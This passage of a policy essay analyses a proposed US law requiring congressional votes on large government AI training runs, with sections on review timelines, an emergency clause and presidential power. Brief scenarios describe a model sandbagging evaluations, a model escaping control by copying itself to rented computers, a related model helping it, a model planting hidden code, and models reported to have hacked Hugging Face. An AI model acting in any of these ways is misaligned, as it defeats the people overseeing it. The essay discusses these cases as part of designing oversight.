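where g is the combined yearly growth rate of algorithms and chips. This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. That makes g equal to ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40, and the best length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On the trend since 2020, the longest runs would reach that limit in about 2027. If algorithms now improve tenfold a year, the best length falls to 4.6 months. A 30-day review would be about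 a ninth of the longer run and a fifth of the shorter one.

New models appear much more often than that. According to 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic released 14 flagship models in the first 265 days of 2026, one every 19 days on average. But some releases share most of their training. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, are one model with different safeguards. The gaps within a single product line are longer. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on May 28, Opus 5 on July 24 and Opus 5.5 on September 22, about two months apart. The gaps between generations are longer still. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, counted just over a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6. A government project could easily fit a month's review into its schedule if it needed a vote for each generation, but it would spend half its time under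 review if it needed a vote for each update.

AI now does much of the work of building AI, which could shorten all these intervals. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that the company's model Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August. The share had been under 1 percent in February, 12 percent in May and 22 percent in July, as 新智元 reported. But Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work that the company measured, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report.

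The effect on speed is harder to measure. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to messier work.

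### Forecasts for 2027, and reasons for doubt

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relied heavily on METR's estimate when it revised its forecasts on November 10. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their methods give dates for this researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

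The group's own record is one reason for caution. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace their earlier scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the scenario's progression from fully automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group also reversed its expectations quickly. Less than three months before the November forecast, under even its most aggressive model, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November was below 4 percent.

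Progress can also accelerate without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason at length. Even two years later, AI led almost none of the research at Anthropic. A new method can therefore produce a burst of progress that later fades, and nobody can yet tell how much of the 2026 burst will last.

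Neither view implies that a 30-day review is impractical at the current pace of AI development. But if the November forecast is right, the Congress that meets in January 2027 could receive requests for systems that change faster than it can review them.

### Five reviews, with and without waiting

Suppose a government project has approval for a run of 10^26 operations and wants to reach 10^29. Because each request is limited to a fourfold increase, the project needs five more approvals for training. Each new model takes 90 days to prepare and 90 days to train, so the five would take 900 days, not counting the time Congress takes to vote.

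If the project files each submission only when it is ready to train, and then stops work until Congress votes, the reviews add 150 days. If it files on day 60 of each preparation period, Congress votes by day 90 and the reviews add no delay. A refusal would still add at least another 30 days, plus the time to write a better request. Engineers can use the chips during the wait for runs below the threshold, or to repeat a run of a size that Congress approved in the past year.

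The independent evaluation is harder to fit in, because the 30 days begin only when the submission is complete, and the submission must include the evaluator's report. METR's team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic before it published its estimate. METR did not publish its judgement of models that Anthropic had on July 15 until November 5, 113 days later. An 11-week evaluation that ended on day 60 of the preparation would have to begin 17 days before the preparation did, while the previous model was still training. The evaluator therefore needs permanent staff inside the project.

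Votes on deployment overlap less with development, since members will want test results from the finished model. The five models could require five more reviews. During each review, engineers would use older models to prepare the next run, so they would lose only the extra speed that the newest model would have provided.

### When research outruns a review

Early filing works only if the submission still describes the training run when Congress votes. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict many years of progress in a few months once AI agents automate AI research. For example, five years of progress in three months would be twenty times the old pace.

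The table shows how long a fourfold increase in effective compute would take at different speeds. The old pace assumes that each year algorithms improve threefold and the project quadruples its computing.

| Speed of progress | Days per fourfold step | Steps during a 30-day review |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 204 | 0.15 |
| Twice as fast, roughly METR's estimate for Anthropic | 102 | 0.3 |
| Seven times as fast | 29 | 1 |
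| Twenty times as fast | 10 | 3 |

At twenty times the old pace, a project might ask to train a model and discover, before the vote, how to make it 64 times more effective with the same number of operations. Paragraph (6) would then require a new submission. If a large improvement came every ten days, no submission would stay accurate for 30 days, and Congress would never vote. The laboratory could avoid this by freezing the training method described in the annex and saving later discoveries for the next request, so that members would know what they were approving, though the model would be worse than the best the laboratory knew how to build.

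Congress would also have had an earlier chance to prevent this, when it voted on whether the previous model could design new models. A member who feared runaway research could have voted against that deployment or insisted on a low computing limit. That vote may matter more than any later vote on the size of a training run.

Congress could also reduce the delay by approving a range in advance, such as every run up to 10^29 operations. This would remove almost all the waiting, but members would be approving the largest model before anyone had tested the smaller ones. The 2001 authorisation of force shows how an approval can later be applied to something Congress had not considered. Congress wrote it for those responsible for the September 11 attacks and gave it no end date, and in 2014 the Obama administration relied on it to fight Islamic State, which did not exist in that form in 2001.

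Fixed annual windows would let members and staff prepare, as they do for the defence bill. But a project that missed a window by a month would wait eleven months for the next one, so each year it would request approval for the largest run it might need. Effective compute grows about twelvefold between windows at the old pace and 144-fold at twice that pace, so annual approval would be close to approving a range in advance.

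A third option is an approval that covers several steps but lapses if the project breaks a condition, for example by leaving a security breach unfixed or scoring poorly on a test for deception. Someone would have to decide whether a breach had been fixed, and that would usually be an official who answers to the President. Letting the *ban* lapse if Congress misses its deadline would be worse, because the President's allies could allow a run by not scheduling a vote.

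The illustrative bill combines early filing with the automatic pause in paragraph (7). Pausing is technically easy, since a laboratory can restart training from a saved copy. Companies have already paused training. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок*, reported that OpenAI suspended some training after discovering that its models had hacked Hugging Face. The pause slows development when progress is fastest, and it depends on tests that a model might deliberately fail. If a project were improving twenty times faster than before, the pause would in practice limit its research to the pace of congressional review.

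### Whether delay would give China the lead

Opponents of a vote object that a Chinese project would keep working while an American one waited. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete was doubling about every four months. At that rate, a rival that kept working through a 30-day review could handle tasks 19 percent longer, and after five such reviews, more than twice as long. If American work stopped for all five, a six-month lead would shrink to about one month. The loss could also compound, since whoever first automates AI research may extend its lead over everyone else.

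The calculation assumes that work stops, which early filing mostly avoids. It also assumes that the government project is the only American one, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could keep training their own models throughout a review. The objection is much stronger if the government has taken over those companies or most of their chips, because then no other American project would be running.

Speed may not protect the American lead. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. A month spent securing the laboratory could then preserve more of the lead than a month of training. The Decoder quoted Anthropic as saying it would be "good for the world" to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. But Anthropic wants a pause that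 others can verify, and a vote in Congress would not slow development in China.

Supporters of a vote reply that a decision important enough for Congress is worth a few weeks' delay. They argue that a month is short compared with the time it takes to prepare a training run that could change the balance of power within or between countries, and that making up for a delay is easier than recovering a stolen or uncontrollable model.

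This reply is convincing at the present pace. But if AI developed at twenty times the old pace, a 30-day wait would delay as much progress as a 20-month wait once did, and a rival moving that fast could overtake a paused project. A mistake would also spread that much further before anyone caught it. Members who believed the race was that close would not have to use the full 30 days, since Congress was able to act in six days in 2001.

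## Exceptions for emergencies

Some emergencies would be over before Congress could vote, even if it moved as quickly as it did in 2001. If hackers were shutting down hospitals and a government laboratory had a model that could stop them, a President would probably use it whatever clause (a) required. In the spring of 1861, as the Civil War began and Congress was out of session, Abraham Lincoln enlarged the army and spent money without its permission. Congress approved his military measures that August. A President who breaks a law once for a good reason will find it easier to break it again without one, so a ban with no exception may not last long.

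A loose exception would do as much damage, because a President can describe almost anything as an emergency. American laws on war, arms sales and national emergencies all let the President act before Congress does, and Presidents have stretched each of them.

### The 60-day clock

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 limits unauthorised fighting to 60 days, counted from when the President reports to Congress or when the report is due, whichever is earlier. The President must report within 48 hours of sending forces into "hostilities", a word the Resolution does not define.

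While Congress was drafting the War Powers Resolution, a House committee wrote that "hostilities" included a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired a shot. The State Department told Congress in 1975 that the word meant units "actively engaged in exchanges of fire". Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* describes how later administrations narrowed it further. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its bombing of Libya no longer counted, partly because few Americans were in danger. In November 2025 Trump officials made a similar argument about air strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs, saying the crews were too far away to hit back. On this reading, a model that attacked another country's banks from a server in Virginia would not be engaged in hostilities.

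Administrations have also restarted the 60-day clock. When American and Iranian forces clashed repeatedly in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988, the Reagan administration reported the incidents as separate events, each with its own 60 days.

### The Iran war of 2026

The United States began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026, without a vote of Congress. President Trump reported the attack on March 2, so the 60 days ended on May 1. In *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, Anderson (2026) found no sign that Trump had used the extension for a safe withdrawal. Instead, Trump wrote to Congress on May 1 that the two sides had not exchanged fire since a ceasefire on April 7 and that the hostilities "have terminated". According to Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already suggested to senators that a ceasefire could "pause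 or stop" the clock.

The argument was weak. The US Navy had been blockading Iranian ports since April 13, and on April 19 an American destroyer fired on and disabled an Iranian ship, which Marines then boarded. By May 5, according to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Iran had attacked American forces more than ten times since the ceasefire. On May 7 the United States bombed the port of Qeshm and the city of Bandar Abbas. An American official said the bombing did not restart the war, according to Axios' *Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers* (2026).

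On June 3 the House voted 215 to 208 for a resolution directing Trump to withdraw from hostilities with Iran unless Congress authorised them. Four Republicans joined the Democrats (Peller, 2026, *House delivers rebuke to Trump with vote to end Iran war*). The resolution made an exception for defence against imminent attacks. The Senate adopted it on June 23 by 50 to 48 (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump*). It was the first time both houses had used this power under the 1973 law. But because it was a concurrent resolution, it probably has no legal force after *Chadha*. The White House said it had "no significance" (ABC News, 2026, *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump*).

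The next day, after Trump had met Republican senators, the Senate rejected a joint resolution that could have become binding law. Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026) reported that two Republicans changed sides, saying they wanted to leave room for negotiations. American strikes resumed on July 7, and Trump called them "defensive" and "limited" in a letter to Congress. The administration seemed to be treating them as a new conflict with its own 60-day period, according to Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump’s Iran War and Prevent the Next One*. Even under that interpretation, the new period ended in early September.

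The House voted again to end the war on July 23, by 214 to 208, but the Senate rejected the resolution on September 24, by 49 to 50. That same day, a group that campaigns for diplomacy with Iran asked a federal court in Washington to declare the war unconstitutional, according to *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War* (Hurowitz, 2026). Judges had dismissed earlier suits over the 60-day limit without deciding whether a President had broken it. The war was still going on in late November. By then Democrats had won both houses in the midterm elections, but Anderson (2026) pointed out in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* that they would still be far short of the votes to override a veto.

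The deadline did have some effect. Anderson argued in May that the administration was adjusting its operations to appear to comply. Senator Susan Collins, a Republican, changed her vote on the war because the 60 days had passed. A date in a statute gives members of the President's party a nonpartisan reason to object. But the President decided when the hostilities had ended, and no funding or authority expired automatically when the facts contradicted him.

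### Arms sales and national emergencies

Congress normally has 15 or 30 days to review a large arms sale, depending on the buyer, but the President can skip the wait by certifying that an emergency requires the sale. In May 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo cited threats from Iran and released 22 sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan, worth about $8 billion. Many of the weapons would take months or years to deliver, so a 30-day review would hardly have delayed them. The three resolutions that Trump vetoed that year concerned these sales. The State Department's inspector general later found that Pompeo had met the law's requirements, but noted that the law does not define an emergency. Secretary of State Marco Rubio used the same power in March 2025 to speed about $4 billion in weapons to Israel, and again in March 2026, after the Iran war began.

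The National Emergencies Act of 1976 does not define an emergency either. A declaration gives the President access to special powers in more than a hundred other laws. It lapses after a year, but the President can renew it by issuing a short notice. Congress originally kept the power to end an emergency by concurrent resolution. After *Chadha* it had to change this to a joint resolution. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of two-thirds.

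Emergencies also persist because other policies come to depend on them. President Carter declared one in November 1979, after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but later Presidents kept renewing the emergency because legal measures against Iran depended on it. Most of the emergencies now in force are likewise a legal basis for economic sanctions. If an agency could keep using a model for as long as a declared emergency lasted, it would soon rely on the model and ask the President to renew the emergency.

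### Acting first and asking afterwards

Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the armed forces need the consent of the Bundestag, the national parliament, to go into action abroad. The Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005 lets the government act first if danger is imminent, or if a public debate would endanger people it is trying to rescue. The government must inform the Bundestag before and during the operation, ask for its approval without delay, and bring the soldiers home if the Bundestag refuses.

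German soldiers began flying people out of Kabul on August 16, 2021, after the Taliban took the city. The Bundestag approved the mission on August 25, one day before the last flights. A 2011 evacuation from Libya ended before the Bundestag could have voted, and the government never asked for approval. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2015 that the government did not need to ask once the soldiers had left, although it had to give parliament a full account. The German rule therefore controls long operations much better than short ones. An AI model can do a great deal in a few days, so an American clause has to limit what officials may do during an emergency as well as how long the emergency lasts.

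Congress cannot copy the German rule exactly, because under *Chadha* a refusal by one house could not end an emergency deployment. The statute can achieve nearly the same result by having the permission expire on a set date unless a joint resolution has become law by then.

The Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, which Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey have introduced repeatedly since 2016, is stricter. It would forbid the President to launch a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. The President could still answer a nuclear attack on the United States or an ally. In later versions, the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must first confirm that such an attack has happened. The exception depends on an event that other people can check, rather than on the President's opinion of a danger,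 as in the arms sale law. Neither house has passed the bill. Critics object that it would make the President wait for the first explosion even if he had firm evidence that an enemy was about to launch.

### The emergency clause

Clause (f) of the illustrative bill takes a short period of action before approval from the German law and a checkable event from the nuclear bill:

> (f) EMERGENCIES. (1) A covered deployment may begin without approval if the President and the head of the agency that will use the model both certify in writing that:
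>
> (A) an attack or accident has begun, or specific evidence shows that one will begin within days;
>
> (B) it threatens many lives or essential systems;
>
> (C) the model can probably prevent much of the harm; and
>
> (D) no model on public sale, and no use that Congress has already approved, could do so.
>
> (2) Within 24 hours, the President must send Congress and the independent evaluator the certificate, the evidence, and a list of the people and systems with access to the model. Within three days, the President must file a submission under clause (d), which may omit the evaluator's report.
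>
> (3) Each house must vote on the submission by the tenth day of use. An approval under this clause lapses after 90 days.
>
> (4) Unless an approval has become law, the use ends after ten days, whether or not Congress has voted. Officials must then delete every copy of the model outside the laboratory. The government may not rely on this clause for more than 20 days in any 12 months.
>
> (5) This clause never permits:
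>
> (A) a covered run, or the use of a model to design or train another;
>
> (B) an attack on people or computers abroad;
>
> (C) police operations, surveillance of people in the United States, or any use in connection with an election; or
>
> (D) the use of a model that came from an unlawful run or has evaded its operators' control.
>
> (6) Nobody needs approval to switch off, isolate or delete a model.

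The second signature, from the head of an agency, is a modest safeguard because the President can dismiss that official. It still helps, since the official must vouch for specific facts and could be prosecuted for inventing them. A judge would be more independent. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the Attorney General can order an emergency wiretap but must apply to a special court within seven days. Those judges know how to weigh evidence for a wiretap, but they would have little basis for deciding whether a model could stop an attack. The bill instead sends the certificate to the evaluator, who can warn members before they vote if the model is unlikely to work.

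Ten days is much shorter than the War Powers Resolution's 60. Just Security's article on ending the war cites a review of nearly 40 operations that Presidents had reported as defence, rescue or the protection of Americans. Thirty of them ended within two days. The article supports bills that would cut the 60 days to 20, and suggests that under a week would be enough. A vote on a model needs slightly longer because members have to read a technical file. The evaluator cannot finish a full report in ten days, so paragraph (3) limits the approval to 90 days instead of the usual two years.

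The yearly limit in paragraph (4) is a response to the restarted clocks. Lawyers can argue for months about whether two rounds of fighting are one war, but a 20-day limit is easy to check. The drawback is that if a third real emergency came within a year, the model would have to stay off until Congress voted. The permission still expires if the House changes its rules to avoid voting.

### Whether training should have an exception

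A training run is too slow to help in most emergencies. With the 90-day runs assumed earlier, the emergency clause would expire before a run was one-eighth complete. If the benefit is months away, as it was with the 2019 arms sales, Congress has time to vote.

A trained model also remains after the emergency ends. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Congress could require the laboratory to delete the model if members refused approval, but nobody could prove that every copy was gone. Members would also vote after the government had spent the money, when a refusal would seem wasteful.

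The bill accepts the risk of short emergency use but not of emergency training, because the list in paragraph (5) can exclude the most dangerous uses, while no similar list could limit what a newly trained model is able to do. There is a respectable argument for the reverse, letting training begin in an emergency and requiring a vote before any use. A model in a locked file harms nobody unless a thief or an official takes it out, whereas ten days of use could do permanent damage. The model might plant hidden code in the systems it was protecting, or write attack software that officials kept after deleting the model. But the reverse arrangement would give the President a finished AGI whenever intelligence about a rival looked alarming, with only the deployment vote left as a check.

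Some training would be quick enough to help in an emergency. A laboratory might spend two days teaching an existing model to recognise a new computer virus. Clause (c) already allows this without a vote if Congress has approved a run at least as large during the past year. A laboratory without that approval would have to use the model as it was.

### A rival weeks from a breakthrough

Suppose intelligence officials report that a Chinese laboratory is six weeks from an AI system that can do the work of the best human researchers, and the President wants to start an American run that night. Clause (f) does not allow it, because another country's progress is neither an attack nor an accident, and because paragraph (5) excludes every covered run.

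The refusal does less harm than it seems to. A 90-day run that began that night would finish about seven weeks after the Chinese breakthrough. Using a finished model that was waiting for approval to do AI research would be more useful, but paragraph (5) forbids that too. The delay in that case could be as long as 30 days, when each day might matter most. Members could vote within a week if they believed the report.

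Congress would have reason to examine reports of a secret AI laboratory before allowing an emergency exception. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" because intelligence estimates predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful and that the United States was ahead. A report about a secret AI laboratory would be harder to check than a count of missile sites. If such reports were enough to trigger the exception, officials who wanted to go ahead with a training run would have a reason to believe the most alarming one.

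### A cyberattack the model could stop

Suppose hackers have shut down hospitals and water plants in several states, and the laboratory's newest model can find the flaw they are using but no public model can. The exception exists for this case. The President and the Secretary of Homeland Security sign the certificate, and engineers connect the model to the affected systems the same evening.

Ten days would often be enough to restore service. The Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel from Texas to the East Coast, was shut for five days after criminals hacked its operator in May 2021. Removing intruders from government networks can take months, and that work would need Congress's approval.

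Officials might prefer to strike back at the attackers' own computers abroad. Paragraph (5) forbids them to use the new model for this, although they could use older tools. This strict rule would prevent the quickest remedy in some attacks. Without it, officials could call almost any military operation defensive, as they did with the July strikes on Iran. Congress could remove most of the pressure by approving the model for cyber defence before any attack, and the engineers would then not need a certificate.

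### A model that has escaped control

If a government model copies itself onto rented computers outside the laboratory and begins to acquire more, paragraph (6) allows anyone to disconnect, isolate or delete it at once. Without this clause, an engineer might hesitate for an hour to ask a lawyer and lose the chance to stop the model.

Finding the copies is harder and may require another powerful model. The emergency clause would permit its use, unless that model had also evaded control. But a model trained in the same way as the escaped one might have the same fault without having shown it, and might help the escaped model instead of helping to find it. Banning related models would be safer if an unrelated model were capable enough for the job, but would leave the government with weaker tools if none were. The bill lets the officials handling the emergency decide whether to use a related model,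 and they must send their evidence to the evaluator within a day.

Those officials would also have a motive to stay silent, because the certificate would reveal to Congress that the project had lost control of a model just when its leaders were hoping for approval of the next run. They might search for the copies with ordinary software and report nothing. Clause (d) would require them to disclose the incident in their next submission, but by then the copies might have spread.

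### A President who has lost an election

A President loses the November election and must leave office on January 20. On January 10, the President certifies that foreign hackers altered the vote count, and orders the laboratory's best model to examine voting machines, read election officials' messages and plan the arrest of suspects.

This has a partial precedent in an order that advisers to President Trump drafted in December 2020 but he never signed. Alleging foreign interference and citing emergency powers, it would have directed the Secretary of Defense to seize voting machines. The Secretary would have had 60 days to write an assessment, which ran past the inauguration.

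The time limit provides no protection here, because ten days from January 10 is January 20. The President's party might control Congress, and even a hostile majority could end the use early only by passing a law, which the President would veto. Only paragraph (5) provides protection. It excludes police operations, surveillance and every use connected with an election, so no certificate could make the order lawful, however alarming the attached evidence. An engineer who received the order would not have to judge whether the hackers were real to know that it was unlawful.

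The exclusion would prevent a state from borrowing the strongest model to defend its voter database, even if a foreign government really did attack it. The state would have to use models sold to the public, or a defence that Congress had approved before the campaign began.

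## The claim that the President may proceed without Congress

A President who has lost the vote on a training run, and has no emergency that fits clause (f), might reply that the run never needed a vote. Lawyers call a power that comes to the President directly from the Constitution inherent authority. Presidents have some, and they mostly use it where Congress has passed no law on the subject. To get past clause (a), a President would need a preclusive power, which Congress may not limit even by statute. The argument would go like this:

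1. AGI is a military and intelligence instrument.
2. The President's powers as Commander in Chief and in foreign affairs cover how the government develops and uses such instruments.
3. Those powers are preclusive.
4. The approval requirement is therefore void, at least in wartime.

Government lawyers could find support for every step of this argument. The armed forces are already under orders to become an "AI-first" fighting force, and a model that broke into foreign networks or planned air strikes would do work that soldiers and spies do now. Roosevelt also began work on the atomic bomb without asking Congress to vote on it, and in January 1950 Truman announced that he had directed the Atomic Energy Commission to work on the hydrogen bomb. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), the Supreme Court called the President the nation's "sole organ" in foreign affairs.

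The best-known argument for preclusive power appears in a 1987 minority report. Congress had investigated the Reagan administration's secret support for the Contras, which continued despite a statutory ban. Eight Republican members, led by Representative Dick Cheney, dissented from the findings. They argued that the Constitution gives the President the leading role in diplomacy, intelligence and the protection of Americans abroad, and that courts should strike down laws that interfere with the core of that role.

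Two weeks after the September 11 attacks, when Cheney was Vice President, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further. It advised that no statute could limit the President's decisions about how much force to use against terrorists, or how and when to use it. *The Commander in Chief at the Lowest Ebb* (Barron and Lederman, 2008) quotes its conclusion that these decisions were "for the President alone".

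The Supreme Court has also used language that helps the President. In 1866 Chief Justice Chase wrote that Congress may not interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns", and the Court repeated this idea in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006). In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) it let a President disregard a statute about passports. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), which gave former Presidents broad immunity from prosecution, the Court said that Congress cannot act on subjects within the President's "conclusive and preclusive" authority.

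### Steel in the Korean War

The Supreme Court has already decided a case about a material that the armed forces needed and civilians also used. In April 1952, with American troops fighting in Korea and steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills. The government argued that nearly every weapon contained steel. The Court ruled 6–3 against Truman, and the companies got their mills back.

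AGI would be a military instrument in much the same sense as steel. It could plan a bombing campaign, but it could also design drugs or process tax returns. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* (1952), the case over President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, Justice Jackson accepted that the President commands the armed forces but denied that this makes the President commander of "the country, its industries and its inhabitants". A President who took over an AI company's data centers without statutory authority would be repeating Truman's seizure almost exactly.

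Jackson's separate opinion has become the standard way to analyse such conflicts. It makes the President's power depend on what Congress has done:

- If Congress has authorised an act, the President's power is at its greatest. A training run that a joint resolution had approved would fall here.
- If Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it, the two branches may share authority in a "zone of twilight". A project that began today with general research money would probably fall here.
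- If Congress has forbidden it, the President's power is at its "lowest ebb". The President can then rely only on presidential powers "minus any constitutional powers of Congress over the matter".

Clause (a) would move the President's power over the project from the zone of twilight to its lowest ebb, so an express ban matters even though Congress could decline to fund a run. The ban would also make the atomic bomb a weak precedent. No law forbade Roosevelt's project, and Congress paid for it in lump sums. Truman gave his order to a commission that Congress had created in a 1946 Act, which also put bomb production under the President's direction.

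### The powers on Congress's side

Jackson's test subtracts Congress's powers from the President's, which leaves the President with much less authority to build something. Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise and support armies, to provide and maintain a navy, and to make rules for both. No money may leave the Treasury without an appropriation, and an appropriation for the army may last no longer than two years. Article IV lets Congress make rules for federal property.

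Together, these powers cover nearly everything in a government AGI project. The chips in a national laboratory and the file that holds the trained model are federal property. The staff either draw federal salaries or work for a contractor that Congress can regulate as a business. Even in the lawsuit over the White House ballroom, the government disclaimed constitutional authority to build it.

Jackson thought that Congress could not take command of the forces away from the President, but that "only Congress can provide him an army or navy to command". Calling AGI a weapon is therefore a poor argument for letting the President build it without Congress, because the Constitution explicitly gives Congress the job of arming the forces. The argument would be stronger if AGI were a tool of diplomacy, since Article I contains much less about diplomacy.

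### How far preclusive power reaches

*Zivotofsky* concerned a 2002 law that let Americans born in Jerusalem have "Israel" listed as their birthplace on their passports. The Court struck the law down because the President alone decides which foreign governments the United States recognises and what territory it accepts as theirs, and the passports would have contradicted his decision. Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting, noted that the Court had never before accepted a President's direct defiance of a statute in foreign affairs. The majority also refused to endorse the government's broader claim to exclusive control of diplomacy, and said the words "sole organ" were not necessary to decide *Curtiss-Wright*. Training a model does not contradict any statement the President has made to a foreign government.

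*Trump v. United States* lists pardons, the dismissal of senior officials and the recognition of foreign governments as examples of preclusive power. Weapons development is not among them, and the Court gave weaker protection to acts in areas where the President shares power with Congress. But the Court also treated the President's discussions with Justice Department officials about investigations as preclusive, which few lawyers had expected. A future Court might add other powers to the category.

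In January 2009, five days before George W. Bush left office, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote that several statements about Congress's war powers in its opinions of 2001 to 2003 no longer reflected its views. One of those statements was that Congress could not regulate the detention and interrogation of enemy prisoners.

Barron and Lederman looked for every occasion since 1789 on which a President had asserted a right to ignore a statute about war, to test many scholars' assumption that Presidents had always claimed such powers. They found that the executive branch did not clearly claim a general power of this kind until 1950, and made a practice of acting on it only after 2001. The Supreme Court had never struck down a statute for limiting how a President conducts a war.

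*Little v. Barreme* (1804) arose from an undeclared naval war with France. Congress had authorised the navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams's administration ordered captains to stop ships coming from French ports as well, and Captain George Little seized one. The Supreme Court made Little pay damages because the order could not legalise a seizure that the statute had not authorised. A laboratory director who began a covered run on the President's word might also be personally liable.

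In June 1940, with France defeated and Britain expecting invasion, Franklin Roosevelt dropped a plan to send the British new torpedo boats after Attorney General Robert Jackson, who joined the Supreme Court a year later, advised that a 1917 law forbade it. Roosevelt did send fifty old destroyers that September, after Jackson interpreted the statutes to allow it. Presidents have more often looked for a favorable interpretation of a law than declared that it did not bind them.

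Barron and Lederman count President Ford's military operations at the end of the Vietnam War as the main exception before 2001. Practice since their article has also been mixed. From 2011 Congress barred the Obama administration from bringing prisoners from Guantánamo Bay to the United States. Obama repeatedly objected to the ban but obeyed it, and the prison was still open when he left office. But in May 2014 his administration exchanged five Taliban prisoners for a captured American soldier without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that a statute required, arguing that notice would have endangered the soldier.

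A President seems more likely to defy a limit on deploying a model than a limit on training one. Training, like other large projects, needs money, buildings and hundreds of willing employees, whereas copying a finished model to a military network is a single act that takes an afternoon.

Barron and Lederman do not regard history as conclusive, and a lawyer for the President could answer that modern weapons leave Congress less time to act than wooden ships did. That argument has some force for a missile attack, but much less for a decision to begin a training run that lasts three months.

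### Nuclear tests and small warheads

Nuclear weapons law resembles the AGI bill more than most of this history does, because it restricts what the government may develop. In 1992 Congress attached limits on nuclear testing to a spending bill. In its *Statement of Administration Policy*, the White House strongly objected to a moratorium, arguing that it would postpone safety improvements and weaken deterrence. Congress still passed the limits, which stopped tests for nine months, allowed a small number for about three years, and then banned underground tests unless another country conducted one.

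George H. W. Bush signed the bill and issued a signing statement. Such a statement has no legal force of its own, but it tells officials how the President reads a new law and may announce that he does not intend to apply parts of it. In *Statement on Signing the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1993* (Bush, 1992), he called the testing section "highly objectionable" because it might prevent necessary tests and made American testing depend on the actions of another country. He promised to seek new legislation. He raised constitutional concerns about two other sections, on preferences for minority-owned businesses and on studies of electricity prices, but did not call the testing section unconstitutional.

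This is good evidence that the White House did not think it had a preclusive power to test. The evidence would be stronger if Bush had been forced to choose between complying and testing. He lost the election a month later and left office during the nine-month pause. President Clinton did not want to test and extended the pause.

In 1993 Congress banned research that could lead to the production of nuclear weapons with a yield below five kilotons, about a third of the Hiroshima bomb's. Ten years later George W. Bush's administration wanted to study such weapons, mainly for destroying buried bunkers. It asked Congress to rescind the ban, according to Medalia (2003) in *Nuclear Weapon Initiatives*. Officials argued that the ban had held back their scientists, and opponents suspected that the administration wanted new weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *Congress Authorizes New Weapons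 Research*. Congress repealed the ban in November 2003, but required its specific authorisation before any low-yield weapon could enter engineering development.

That rule worked as intended once. In 2018 the Trump administration wanted a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles, and Congress passed a law allowing the Secretary of Energy to develop it. The same law weakened the rule for later weapons. Under the note now in the U.S. Code's *Requirements for Specific Request for New or Modified Nuclear Weapons* (2026), the Secretary only has to make a specific request for funding before starting engineering work on a low-yield weapon. A defence act of December 2025 updated the note's cross-reference but did not change its substance.

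A broader rule in the same part of the U.S. Code still bars the Secretary from taking any new or modified warhead beyond the feasibility stage unless an Act of Congress authorises money for the work. Like clause (a), it applies before the weapon exists, and it has survived several administrations that believed strongly in presidential power. However, a warhead programme lasts years and needs factories, so a President gains little by starting one illegally. A President would be more tempted to proceed illegally with an AGI project that already had its chips.

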